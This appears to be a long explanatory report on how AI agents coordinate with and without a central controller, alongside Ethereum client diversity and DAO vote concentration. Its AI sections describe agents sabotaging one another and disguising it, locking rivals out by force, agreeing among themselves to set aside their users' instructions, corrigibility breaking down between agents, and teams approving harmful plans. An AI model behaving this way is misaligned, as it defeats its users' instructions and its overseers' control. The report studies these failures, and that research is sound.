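|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 0.74 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 0.73 | 1.96 | 1.70 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 0.11 |

A group needs at least three members to be worth joining, and at most seven for its leader to have reason to behave. For all 30 agents to belong to such a group, they need between five and ten leaders. A single leader would be too powerful, and fifteen pairs would leave their members worse off than working alone.

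Dividing authority in this way gives up fairly little of the possible saving. Thirty agents working alone pay a total of 30 per round. One honest leader would reduce the total to 18.4, and five groups of six would reduce it to 20. The agents would give up 1.6 of a possible saving of 11.6 in return for leaders worth trusting.

The limits depend heavily on the conditions. If an exploited member leaves only half the time (*a* = 0.5), the largest accountable group has five agents, so 30 agents need at least six leaders. If terms last 20 rounds instead of five, the maximum falls to three, and the only possible arrangement is ten groups of three. If the loss from giving up control is 0.9 instead of 0.6, a group needs at least ten agents to be worth joining, which is too many for its leader to have reason not to exploit its members. In that case, no number of leaders works.

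### Two assumptions behind the upper limit

The upper limit depends on how a leader benefits from its members. In this model, members are useful to an honest leader only because they share a fixed cost, and that benefit shrinks as the group grows. By contrast, a company that earns $10 a month from each customer loses $10 a month when one leaves, however many customers it has. Exit could then restrain the company at any size, if $10 a month outweighed what it could gain by cheating a customer.

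Members in the model also leave one by one, as each discovers that it is a victim. Suppose instead that all 29 followers of a single leader would leave for good as soon as it exploited any of them. With the numbers above, the leader would lose about 92 and could gain at most 57 in a term, so it would do better to treat everyone well. The agents could then have a single leader, the most efficient arrangement, without being exploited. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that collective exit, reputation, audits or legal penalties could hold larger groups to account.

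Collective exit requires members to know how the leader treats the others. Experiments with Chilean fishers, which Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite, suggest that this information matters. The fishers often formed one group that included everybody when monitoring was cheap, but formed more and smaller groups without monitoring.

### Thirty agents and twenty terms

The simulations used the same costs and five-round terms, with 30 agents based on GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models in the study. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues ran five matched pairs of runs. Each run lasted 20 terms, which the paper calls epochs. One run in each pair had a centralized start, in which a randomly chosen agent led all 30. The other had a decentralized start, in which all the agents began free and could volunteer to lead. One volunteer became leader, and the other agents could join it or work alone.

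After the first term, both kinds of run followed the same rules:

1. Every member that its leader exploited must leave.
2. Leaders decide whether to continue, and the remaining members decide whether to stay.
3. Free agents may volunteer to lead, and the simulation picks one volunteer at random.
4. Everyone else who is free joins a leader or works alone.

An agent that leaves a group cannot rejoin it immediately. Each time the agent later chooses a group, it has a 50% chance of regaining the option to rejoin. Agents see each group's size and remember how their own leaders treated them, but they do not learn how leaders treated other agents.

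The agents were told to maximize their own total payoff, and the prompts used the neutral phrase "alternative treatment" for exploitation. A leader that took from its members was therefore following its instructions, so the simulations are poor evidence of how much Luna would exploit its members without those instructions. They do show how leaders instructed this way behave when the only check on them is that members leave.

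In the table, a term counts as polycentric if at least two groups have between three and seven agents.

| Outcome | Centralized start | Decentralized start |
|---|---|---|
| Polycentric terms | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of three to seven | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Members' time under exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the surplus | 104.4% | 91.9% |
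| Members' share of the surplus | −4.4% | 8.1% |
| Runs in which members lost as a group | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Several centers emerged in all ten runs, including the five that began with one leader in charge of every agent. But the threshold for "polycentric" is low, because two groups of three agents meet it whatever the other 24 are doing. Agents spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of the size that the model recommends. The groups were also unstable. Agents flocked to large groups, one of which reached 14 members, because these required less of each member. The leaders then exploited the members, the victims left, and new groups formed. No run stayed polycentric for more than ten terms in a row.

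A leaders' share above 100% means that the followers as a whole were worse off than if everyone had worked alone. Suppose one leader exploits all 29 of its followers. Each follower loses 1/30 as its share of the fixed cost, 0.6 from giving up control and 0.4 to the leader. The total is 1.03, compared with 1 for an agent working alone, so the followers together are worse off by 0.97 per round. The leader bears 0.03 of the fixed cost and collects 11.6, so it is 12.57 better off than it would be alone. The group as a whole gains 11.6 per round, and the leader's gain is 108% of that.

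With these costs, an exploited member of a group of any size is worse off than an independent agent. In a group of five, an exploited member loses 0.2 per round and an unexploited member gains 0.2, so the members as a whole break even if their leader exploits half of them. The observed exploitation rates of 52.9% and 42.2% are on either side of half, which may explain why members as a group lost in one condition and gained in the other, although the real groups varied in size.

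Delegation produced a total gain under both starts, but it often left some agents worse off than they would have been without it. Even after a decentralized start, the members kept only about a twelfth of what the group gained. Starting with dispersed authority seemed to help, but with only five runs of each kind, the differences could be partly luck, and the researchers present them as descriptive results rather than statistical tests. The members' shares also seem to include the first term, when the centralized start forced 29 agents under one leader, so some of the gap in shares between the two starts may come from that term alone.

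Neither condition kept one leader in charge throughout, and the two differed only in how they began. The runs therefore cannot show whether members would have done better or worse under a permanent controller.

### The larger model exploited more often

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, the decisions that Luna had faced after the first term. Sol received the same rules, situation and history, but not Luna's choices. Its answers had no effect on the runs.

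| Decision | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteered to lead (4,551 decisions) | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Began exploiting at least one more member (1,988 decisions) | 31.8% | 41.8% |
| The same, in groups of three to seven | 20.8% | 31.5% |
| The same, in groups of more than seven | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Almost every agent wanted to lead, so willingness to lead can't be used to predict how a model will behave as leader. Both models exploited members more often in groups above the accountable size, as the theory predicts. But Luna's overall rate is higher than its rate in either of the two size ranges, so it must have exploited members most often in groups of two, which neither range includes. By the formula, a leader has the most to lose in groups of that size. Luna's leaders may have expected to lose their only member anyway, since a member is worse off in a pair than working alone.

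When Sol exploited, it chose 74% of the available members on average, compared with 82% for Luna. But Sol began exploiting much more often, so it added more victims per decision (1.01 against 0.67). It also began more often than Luna in the second to fourth rounds of a term. Starting later earns less, because a leader that exploits a member from the first round collects for all five.

The gap between the models was wider in runs with a decentralized start, where Sol began exploitation 44% of the time and Luna 28%, than in runs with a centralized start, where the figures were 39% and 36%. The two models made the same choice in 66% of all cases, compared with about 53% if their choices had been unrelated. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do not report how often Luna would make the same choice if given the same case twice, so some of the disagreement may be random, though randomness alone would not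 make one model consistently harsher.

Since Sol only answered questions about a world Luna had created, the comparison does not show how a society of Sol agents would develop. Its leaders might exploit more, or its members might learn to avoid them.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues raise the possibility that leaders running on the same model all give in to the same temptation. Every leader in their ten runs was Luna, but they did not test whether Luna leaders tend to turn on their members at the same time.

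### Members who can be replaced

In the simulations, every exploited member had to leave. According to the theory, that should keep a leader of up to seven agents from exploiting them. Yet in groups of that size, Luna began exploiting members in a fifth of its decisions, and Sol in almost a third.

The two models' written explanations suggest why they chose differently. The researchers sorted the explanations into four themes, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. In the 440 cases where Sol chose to exploit and Luna did not, the lasting rise in the model's share of the fixed cost after members left made up 67% of the weight in Luna's explanations and 3% in Sol's. The expectation that newcomers or returning members would fill the empty places made up 65% of the weight in Sol's explanations and 15% in Luna's. A model's explanation doesn't prove what caused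 its choice, but Sol's main theme reflected a real difference between the simulation and the theory.

The theory assumes that a lost member is gone for good. In the simulation, a newcomer could join in the same transition in which the victim left, in which case the leader lost nothing. The threat of leaving works only if the place stays vacant long enough to make exploitation unprofitable. By the formulas, that takes at least 14 rounds in a group of three, or almost three terms, and about 200 rounds in a group of seven, which is twice the length of a run.

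If a vacant place is always filled after one term, the largest accountable group has two agents, which is smaller than the smallest group worth joining. Exit alone therefore cannot support honest leadership in a group of any size, even if authority is divided among more leaders.

Compulsory exit probably made the check look stronger than it would be elsewhere. A person whose AI agent belongs to a badly run network may not notice the harm, or may stay because moving is a nuisance, and either would lower *a*. But the secrecy of the simulation weakened the check, because a leader could exploit one member and recruit another that had no way of finding out.

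The farmers who ran their own irrigation systems in Nepal met every year, made the rules together, appointed monitors and punished rule-breakers. They could also leave, but that right is of little use to someone whose field is on the canal. A Luna agent could leave its leader, but it could do none of the other things, and it could not even warn the next member about the leader it had left.

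## Agents with conflicting orders, and agents that coordinate unasked

Agents without a leader have nobody to settle their disputes. This matters most when they have incompatible orders, which is likely in an ecosystem where each agent works for a different owner.

### Three agents, one program

Anthropic tested such a conflict with several Claude models, after seeing similar behavior in real use. In each episode, the researchers told three copies of one model to convert the same Python program, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript, without telling any copy about the others. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and the program was on a fourth that all three could change. The researchers watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

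The three orders were incompatible. All the models quickly took the other agents' work for deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another, protected their own changes and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Their suspicion was wrong at first, because each agent was only following its own, equally legitimate order.

An episode could end in four ways:

- Force: one agent shut the others out.
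- Passivity: all but one gave up.
- Truce: all three agreed on a way to stop.
- No settlement: they were still fighting when the time ran out.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce.

The 98% describes only how those episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic concludes that greater capability does not reliably bring greater restraint, and that more capable models can use force sooner. The agents could undo the damage in this experiment, but an hour-long lockout at a hospital might be much worse, even if the agents later made peace.

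In many of the truces, the agents apologized in writing, removed their hostile programs, explained that their orders conflicted and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they instead held a contest to see which language ran fastest. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and the losers conceded. The contests were peaceful, but two agents stopped following their users' instructions under an agreement those users had never seen, and the rules favored the agent that proposed them.

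### What a controller would have changed

A controller could have prevented the conflict by choosing a language before the work began. A much weaker authority would also have helped, such as an administrator who let only one agent change the program at a time and let no agent lock out the others.

But contradictory orders can come from a controller too. In this experiment, the same researchers wrote all three orders. A manager who tells one worker to cut costs and another to add features creates a similar conflict. The manager can at least withdraw one of the orders once the workers report the problem, but they have to report it before they start to fight, which these agents often failed to do.

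Anthropic did not run a version with an orchestrator, so the experiment does not measure how much one would have helped. If the three orders had come from three separate companies, a controller would also have had to disappoint at least two of them. It could end the conflict with less waste, but the fairness of the result would depend on how it chose.

### Conventions that nobody imposed

Agents can also coordinate without being asked, as the sellers did when they matched one another's prices. Copies of one model often make the same choice without any contact. In other cases, agents start with different choices and come to agree by interacting.

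Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. Two agents are drawn at random from a population of 24, and each chooses one of ten letters. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, but its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a population, and no reward depends on the whole group agreeing.

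Every population settled on one letter anyway. Three of the four models did so by round 15, while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agreed about as quickly. In a version with two letters, Q and M, agents based on Llama 3.1 kept their letter after 99.4% of matches and switched after 97.3% of mismatches. The populations converged because a letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches, so more agents keep it.

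The populations also favored particular letters even when individual agents did not, so a test of single agents with no history would miss this bias. Before its first meeting, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. By the third meeting it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time.

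Ashery and colleagues then took populations that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always played the other one. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole population switched. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The 2% was a single added agent in a population of 48. In a similar experiment with people, the share needed was about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the less favored letter without any added agents.

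### A thousand agents

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed even the reward. Each agent starts with one of two arbitrary options. One agent at a time sees what all the others currently support and chooses again, with no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree. If *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, the chance that an agent picks the first option is close to

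½ · [1 + tanh(*β* · *m*)]

for nearly all the models tested. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and *β* measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Suppose 60% of a group supports the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 1, an agent picks that option 60% of the time and the majority stays about where it is. With *β* = 3, the agent picks it 77% of the time and the majority grows.

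Complete agreement requires a *β* of about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models *β* falls as the group grows, so agreement becomes very unlikely beyond a certain size. De Marzo and colleagues put this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's *β* was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs within about ten choices per agent, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

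The result for 1,000 agents is less certain than it sounds, because GPT-4 Turbo's time to reach agreement at that size comes from a single run. The task was also very easy. Öz (2026) points out in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that the choice had no right answer and no consequences, and that real cooperation would also require agents to divide up work and resist a wrong majority.

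### When the majority is wrong

A later paper tests whether agents do resist. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, replaced the arbitrary options with 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels, and tested nine models. The formula needs one more number, *h*, for the model's own preference:

½ · [1 + tanh(*β* · (*m* + *h*))]

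When *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks its preferred opinion 69% of the time, and support for that opinion grows to about 99%. But if 94% of the group holds the other opinion, the same agent picks its preferred one only 6% of the time, so the group stays where it is. A group tends to stay stuck when more than about 72% of its agents hold the opinion they would not otherwise choose.

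Outsiders can push a group over that line. By the same formula, 20 stubborn agents could overturn the preferred opinion in a group of 50, and the group would keep the new opinion after they left. In an experiment with Gemma 3 27B, 35 stubborn agents caused a lasting switch on a pair of opinions about sex and gender. On energy, the group returned to renewables even after 225 stubborn agents had joined and left. For some pairs, fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough. Groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a small Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

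"Misaligned" here means only that a group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose if it started evenly split. The pairs of opinions included cats and dogs. The agents also had little besides the majority to base their answers on, since they saw a list of the others' opinions without reasons and did not see their own previous answer. An agent with a task, a memory and some evidence might conform less.

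Larger groups can also be more predictable without being fairer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran the naming game with pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Interaction strengthened some individual preferences, created new ones and reversed others. For example, Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, but groups of six or more favored "gay". Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always settled on the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The researchers simulated the large groups using the models' measured probabilities instead of running thousands of models. If such a convention affected how agents describe or rank people, a fairness test on one agent could miss it.

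In 2026, agents from leading laboratories also coordinated in ways that their developers had not intended, according to Anderson.

### Agents that wait alone but act together

Developers mostly test models one at a time, so it matters whether a model that is safe alone stays safe in a group. One property they want is corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off.

An agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to be corrigible. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of costing 10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the agent instead asks first, and the user approves the action only when it is good, the average rises to 6.

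*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that this reason can disappear when there is a second agent. In the paper's example, two nations have AI systems that respond to cyber threats. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or switch itself off. The table gives the first nation's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second system waits | Second system acts | Second system is off |
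|---|---|---|---|
| First system waits | 6, 6 | 2, 4 | 5, 0 |
| First system acts | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 4, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it is corrigible on its own. If both wait, neither gains by acting instead. But if the second acts, the first gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting, so it acts too. It is therefore also stable for both to act, although each nation then gets half of what it would get if both waited.

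The bad outcome is possible but not inevitable. With these payoffs, a system should act only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. The payoffs are invented, and the model leaves out communication, which might let the two sides reassure each other. A common controller could order both systems to wait, but rival nations are unlikely to accept one.

A single overseer does not always solve the problem either. Agrawal and colleagues also analyze two agents with the same human and the same payoffs. The human sometimes makes mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough prefers to act without asking. In one version, an agent waits if it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

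If the effects of the agents' actions simply add up, corrigibility carries over to a group of any size. It can fail if the combined effect differs even slightly from the sum. Suppose an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4, so it would wait if it were alone, but two agents acting together produce an extra 0.15. If the other agent acts, the first expects its own action to add 0.55 and no longer waits.

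### Less ethical as an organization

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, used 12 tasks to compare a single agent with a team built from the same model. Ten asked for business advice in situations based on American enforcement cases, such as a regional bank that wants more profit from its loans. The other two were programming tasks, one to recommend news articles when false stories attract more views and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

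Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved more for the business than single agents did, but behaved less ethically. A grader based on the rules that Anthropic publishes for Claude rated the ethics of the business advice from 1 to 7, and the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the teams. This was partly because single agents more often refused the job, which earned a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also rated the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

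Shen and colleagues found two causes in the transcripts. One was that splitting up the work narrowed what each agent considered. An agent that only had to make a financial forecast did not ask whether the plan was legal, while a single agent saw the whole problem. The other was that when an agent objected, the others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In the programming teams, reviewers often approved work without comparing it with their own. For example, one agent wrote a balanced method for ranking news, then approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation.

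These results are weak evidence against decentralization in particular, because many of the teams had managers. The researchers varied the structure, size and roles across 90 consulting teams, and structure made little difference. Hierarchies and teams with a central hub were, if anything, slightly less ethical and slightly less effective. A manager that passes on the task but leaves out the ethical limits can cause the problem.

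The choice of model mattered more. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap fell from 0.483 to 0.045 for business advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, and from 0.154 to 0.007 for the sepsis task. It stayed at 0.142 for the news task, where the single agent and the team improved by the same amount. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

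### How easily bad ideas spread

Other tests suggest that current models resist some kinds of bad influence quite well. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) placed one agent with an ideology to promote in a team of six that was writing software. Some ideologies were harmless, such as devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people.

The harmless ideas spread more or less easily among all the models, but the harmful ones spread less. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 never adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 were susceptible to it. Ideas also spread much less when the first agent could contact only one teammate. In longer chains of agents, many messages became milder as each agent reworded them. A short warning in an agent's instructions made that agent almost immune.

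Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited". Anderson suggests that the spread may have been easy to stop partly because ideas that would really catch on among agents are hard to simulate. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), safeguards reduced the spread of misaligned goals but did not end it.

A company that runs all the agents can add such a warning to all their instructions at once, whereas in an open ecosystem each owner has to add it separately. But if the company uses only one model and that model is susceptible, any agent it fails to warn is at risk. An ecosystem with several models will probably include some that resist without a warning.

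## Ethereum and organizations governed by token votes

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain, and a long-running test of a system designed to have no central controller. Its developers have long used variety in software as a safeguard. Ethereum also bears on equity, because people who put in more money get more votes, both on Ethereum itself and in many organizations built on it.

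### Why two thirds must agree

Anyone who deposits 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, can run a validator, which votes on additions to the record. The deposit is the validator's stake. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a guide on Ethereum's website, the validators reach agreement as follows:

1. Every 12 seconds, the system picks one validator at random to propose a block, which is a batch of transactions.
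2. Other validators run the transactions again to check them, and a random committee votes on the block. Over 32 of these turns, or 6.4 minutes, every validator votes once.
3. The first block of each 32-turn period is a checkpoint. It gains provisional approval when validators with at least two thirds of all stake vote for it. It normally becomes final when the next checkpoint gets the same support.

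The two-thirds threshold is a compromise between the risk that an outage stops blocks from becoming final and the risk that two conflicting blocks both become final. If a block needs a share *q* of the stake to become final, blocks can still become final with up to 1 − *q* of the stake absent. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators with at least 2*q* − 1 of the stake cheat by voting for both, which is a provable offense. With *q* at one half, this could happen without anyone cheating. With *q* at 90%, it would require 80% of the stake to cheat, but an outage affecting 11% would stop blocks from becoming final. With *q* at two thirds, blocks can become final with up to one third of the stake absent, and a conflict requires at least one third to cheat.

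Ethereum destroys about 1% of a validator's stake if it cheats alone, but can destroy all of it if many others cheat at around the same time. The larger penalty makes a coordinated attack expensive and makes it risky to run the same faulty program as everyone else.

### One faulty program

Validators can choose among several programs, called clients, that do the same job. Separate teams write them in different programming languages, following a common specification. *Client diversity*, another guide on Ethereum's website, describes how this variety helped in 2016. Attackers found a way to make Geth, then the dominant client, perform a slow operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not have the weakness and kept the network running while developers repaired Geth.

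The damage a faulty client can do depends on its share of the stake and on whether it stops or keeps running and produces wrong results.

| Faulty client's share of stake | It stops working | It keeps voting, but for an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | The other 80% continue to make blocks final | The other 80% reject the block |
| 40% | No block becomes final, because only 60% can vote | No block becomes final, because neither side has two thirds |
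| 70% | No block becomes final, because only 30% can vote | The invalid block becomes final |

If a client with 40% of the stake stops, Ethereum begins to drain the absent validators' deposits after four periods without a final block. Of every 100 units of stake, the remaining validators hold 60, and they need two thirds of the total to make blocks final, so the absent stake has to shrink from 40 units to 30. Owners who chose the faulty client would lose a quarter of their deposits before the others could make blocks final again.

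The 70% case is much worse. eth2book's *Part 2*, a technical handbook by Benjamin Edgington, estimates that the faulty record could become final within 13 minutes, too fast for anyone to intervene. Validators that had voted for it could not rejoin the correct record without losing stake. Developers would have to copy the fault into the other clients or abandon a record that two thirds of the stake had approved. The scenario is plausible, since one client, Prysm, appeared to have 68.1% of validators in January 2022.

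The software cannot settle such a crisis, so users, exchanges and developers would have to agree among themselves which record to follow. *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* calls people "the last line of defense" for this reason. Ethereum's community has had to organize this kind of emergency response twice.

### The Prysm failure

Prysm failed on December 4, 2025, when its share was much smaller. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer Offchain Labs, traces the failure to votes from computers that had probably fallen behind the rest of the network. These votes referred to a block from the previous 6.4-minute period. To check one, Prysm replayed old blocks to reconstruct the state of the whole system at that earlier point. Some computers running Prysm tried to do this more than 700 times at once for the same checkpoint and became too busy to propose blocks or vote on time.

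The fault had been on test networks for a month, but nothing there had triggered it. On the real network it affected nearly every computer running Prysm. Voting participation among validators fell to 75%. The network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and validators lost about 382 ether in rewards. The developers heard of the problem at 3:30 a.m. and an hour later told users to change one setting. Participation was above 95% again by 7:12 a.m., about four and a half hours after the problem began.

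Users barely noticed, because validator participation stayed at 75%, above the two thirds needed for finality. Other clients kept producing and finalizing blocks. If Prysm had still had its 2022 share, its failure would have stopped finality. The quick recovery was partly luck, because the latest version already contained the setting that avoided the problem. It also depended on one small team to find the setting and tell everyone about it.

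Two failures in May 2023 show that separate programs can share a weakness. Votes for old blocks overloaded two clients, Prysm and Teku, and participation fell to 40% one day and 31% the next. Prysm alone could not have caused that, because it had only about 33% of the network. Finality stopped both times, for about an hour on the second day, and returned without anyone intervening. A third client, Lighthouse, kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs concedes that this was the better choice on those two days, but argues that it would have done harm if the network had split into competing versions. Using different clients gave the network some protection because their developers had judged differently which danger was worse.

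Users who leave one popular client can also concentrate on another. After the December failure, Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm and so has an interest in the comparison, warned that Lighthouse might have passed 56% of the network. Flashbots' *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, which counts differently, found that validators using only Lighthouse accounted for 39% of the time slots for blocks that month, up from 26% in January. On either figure, a crash of Lighthouse alone would probably have stopped finality. Ethereum's penalties give users a reason to avoid the most popular client, but they did not keep Lighthouse from reaching this share.

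Variety has running costs as well. *Unveiling Ethereum's P2P Network* (2025) traces connection problems to differences in how clients find one another and disconnect.

A more recent case is the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin. On August 26, 2026, the developers of Core Lightning, one of the programs used to run the network, told operators who could not install a security fix to disconnect. Kumar (2026) found in *Does Client Diversity Protect the Lightning Network?* that 22% of the computers running Core Lightning went offline overnight and that the rest of the network was barely affected. But a rival program, LND, runs on 80% of the public computers, which hold 84% of the capacity. Kumar concludes that the damage depends on whether a fault reaches the network's hubs, not on how many computers run the faulty program. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the network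 would cope with a similar fault in LND.

### When a central provider fails

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, rents computing power to other companies. Its outage on October 19 and 20, 2025, began in a system that maintains the list of addresses other computers use to reach one of its databases. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, three copies of a program, each in a separate location, install updated lists. One copy was running unusually late and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which had just installed the newest list, then deleted the old one as part of routine cleanup. That left the database with no addresses, and no copy of the program could repair the damage.

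Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours, but the trouble continued for another twelve. The system that manages Amazon's servers had lost contact with many of them. So many servers tried to reconnect at once that their attempts expired before the system could process them. AWS had no established procedure for this.

| Failure | What went wrong | Duration | Effect on users | Recovery |
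|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, May 12, 2023 | Old votes overloaded at least two clients | About 1 hour | No final blocks, but transactions continued | Without intervention |
| Ethereum, December 4, 2025 | Old votes overloaded one client | About 4.5 hours | Hardly any | A changed setting |
| AWS, October 2025 | Copies of one program interfered with each other | About 14.5 hours | Many services failed | Manual repair |

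The durations do not show that decentralized systems recover faster, since Ethereum maintains one record while AWS runs a huge range of services that depend on each other. The causes are easier to compare. Amazon ran three copies of the program in separate places to guard against breakdowns, but they all followed the same rules, and a rare coincidence of timing made them fail together. Ethereum's clients follow different rules for handling the same problem, and one of them usually keeps working.

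Many businesses in the blockchain industry rely on Amazon too. Weiss (2025), in *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*, reports that the outage disrupted Coinbase, a digital currency exchange, and Robinhood, a broker that earns much of its revenue from digital currencies. An AWS fault that April had already hit the exchanges Binance and KuCoin. These companies are centrally managed, so their failures do not show that any blockchain stopped. But customers who reach their money through such a company lose access when its cloud provider fails. Validators can also depend on a cloud provider, and eth2book warns that Ethereum would have a single point of failure if more than a third of them ran on one provider's servers, even if they used different clients.

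Having no controller does not guarantee reliability either. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other blockchains have had several.

### Who holds the votes

Validators earn rewards in proportion to their stake. *Frequently Asked Questions*, on Ethereum's website, points out that everyone therefore earns the same percentage, so large validators do not grow faster than small ones. They still hold more, however, and people with no stake earn nothing. Services that let customers stake less than 32 ether allow more people to take part, but may leave a few organizations in control of much of the stake.

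Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) raise the same issue more sharply. A DAO is a group that makes decisions by voting and uses programs on a blockchain to carry them out, for example to spend a common fund or change the rules of a lending service. Members usually have one vote per token, and tokens can be bought and sold. Members who don't want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to a representative.

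Researchers use two main measures of how concentrated the votes are. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two randomly chosen holdings, divided by twice the average holding. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one of many holders has nearly everything. The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together have a majority of the votes.

Suppose three members hold 30, 15 and 10 tokens, and another 45 members hold one each. The two largest holders have 45 of the 100 votes and the three largest have 55, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 3. *Does Delegation Deliver?* (2026) uses a threshold of one third for validators, because a third of the stake is enough to block finality. With that threshold, the coefficient in the example is 2.

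The Gini coefficient in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.95 if 432 people open accounts but hold no tokens, although the same three members still control every decision. A very high Gini coefficient may therefore mean only that a DAO has many inactive accounts, so the Nakamoto coefficient is a better guide to who can win a vote.

Low turnout concentrates power further. If the 45 small holders cast only four votes between them, the total is 59, and the largest holder's 30 votes are a majority.

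### What the voting records show

Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied 54 DAOs using data from October 5, 2026. In the 52 with usable records of delegates, the figures for the median DAO were:

| Measure | Median |
|---|---|
| Largest delegate's share of delegated votes | 42% |
| Five largest delegates' share | 89% |
| Ten largest delegates' share | 98% |
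| Delegates needed for half of delegated votes | 2 |
| Votes cast, as a share of all tokens | 4.3% |

At that turnout, a holder of 2.2% of all tokens could win a typical vote unless additional holders voted against them or the rules required more votes.

Most DAOs require a minimum number of votes, called a quorum, to prevent a small minority from making decisions. Madhwal and colleagues could compare the quorum with the delegates' votes in 49 DAOs. In 24 of them, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, so the rule gave no such protection. In another 11, the quorum was higher than all the delegated votes combined, so the DAO could not pass anything unless more members delegated or voted.

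A delegate who can meet the quorum may still lose the vote, and the study does not show that large delegates abuse their position or work together. It also counts accounts rather than people, so power would be even more concentrated than it looks if some people have several accounts. The sample covers only DAOs whose tokens trade on a market and whose votes take place on a blockchain, so other DAOs may differ.

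Other studies also found that voting power is concentrated. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) examined 48 votes at Uniswap, a DAO that governs a trading service. On average, the largest voter cast 46% of the votes and the two largest cast 65%, although concentration declined slowly over the period. According to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of 342 DAOs found that voters with more than 5% of the vote on a proposal held 76.2% of the voting power. Part of the cause is that founders, investors and early users often get large allocations when DAOs first hand out tokens.

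Growth does not seem to make votes in DAOs less concentrated. Madhwal and colleagues found that DAOs with a higher total token value had more delegates and token holders, but their votes were not detectably less concentrated. The comparison included only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

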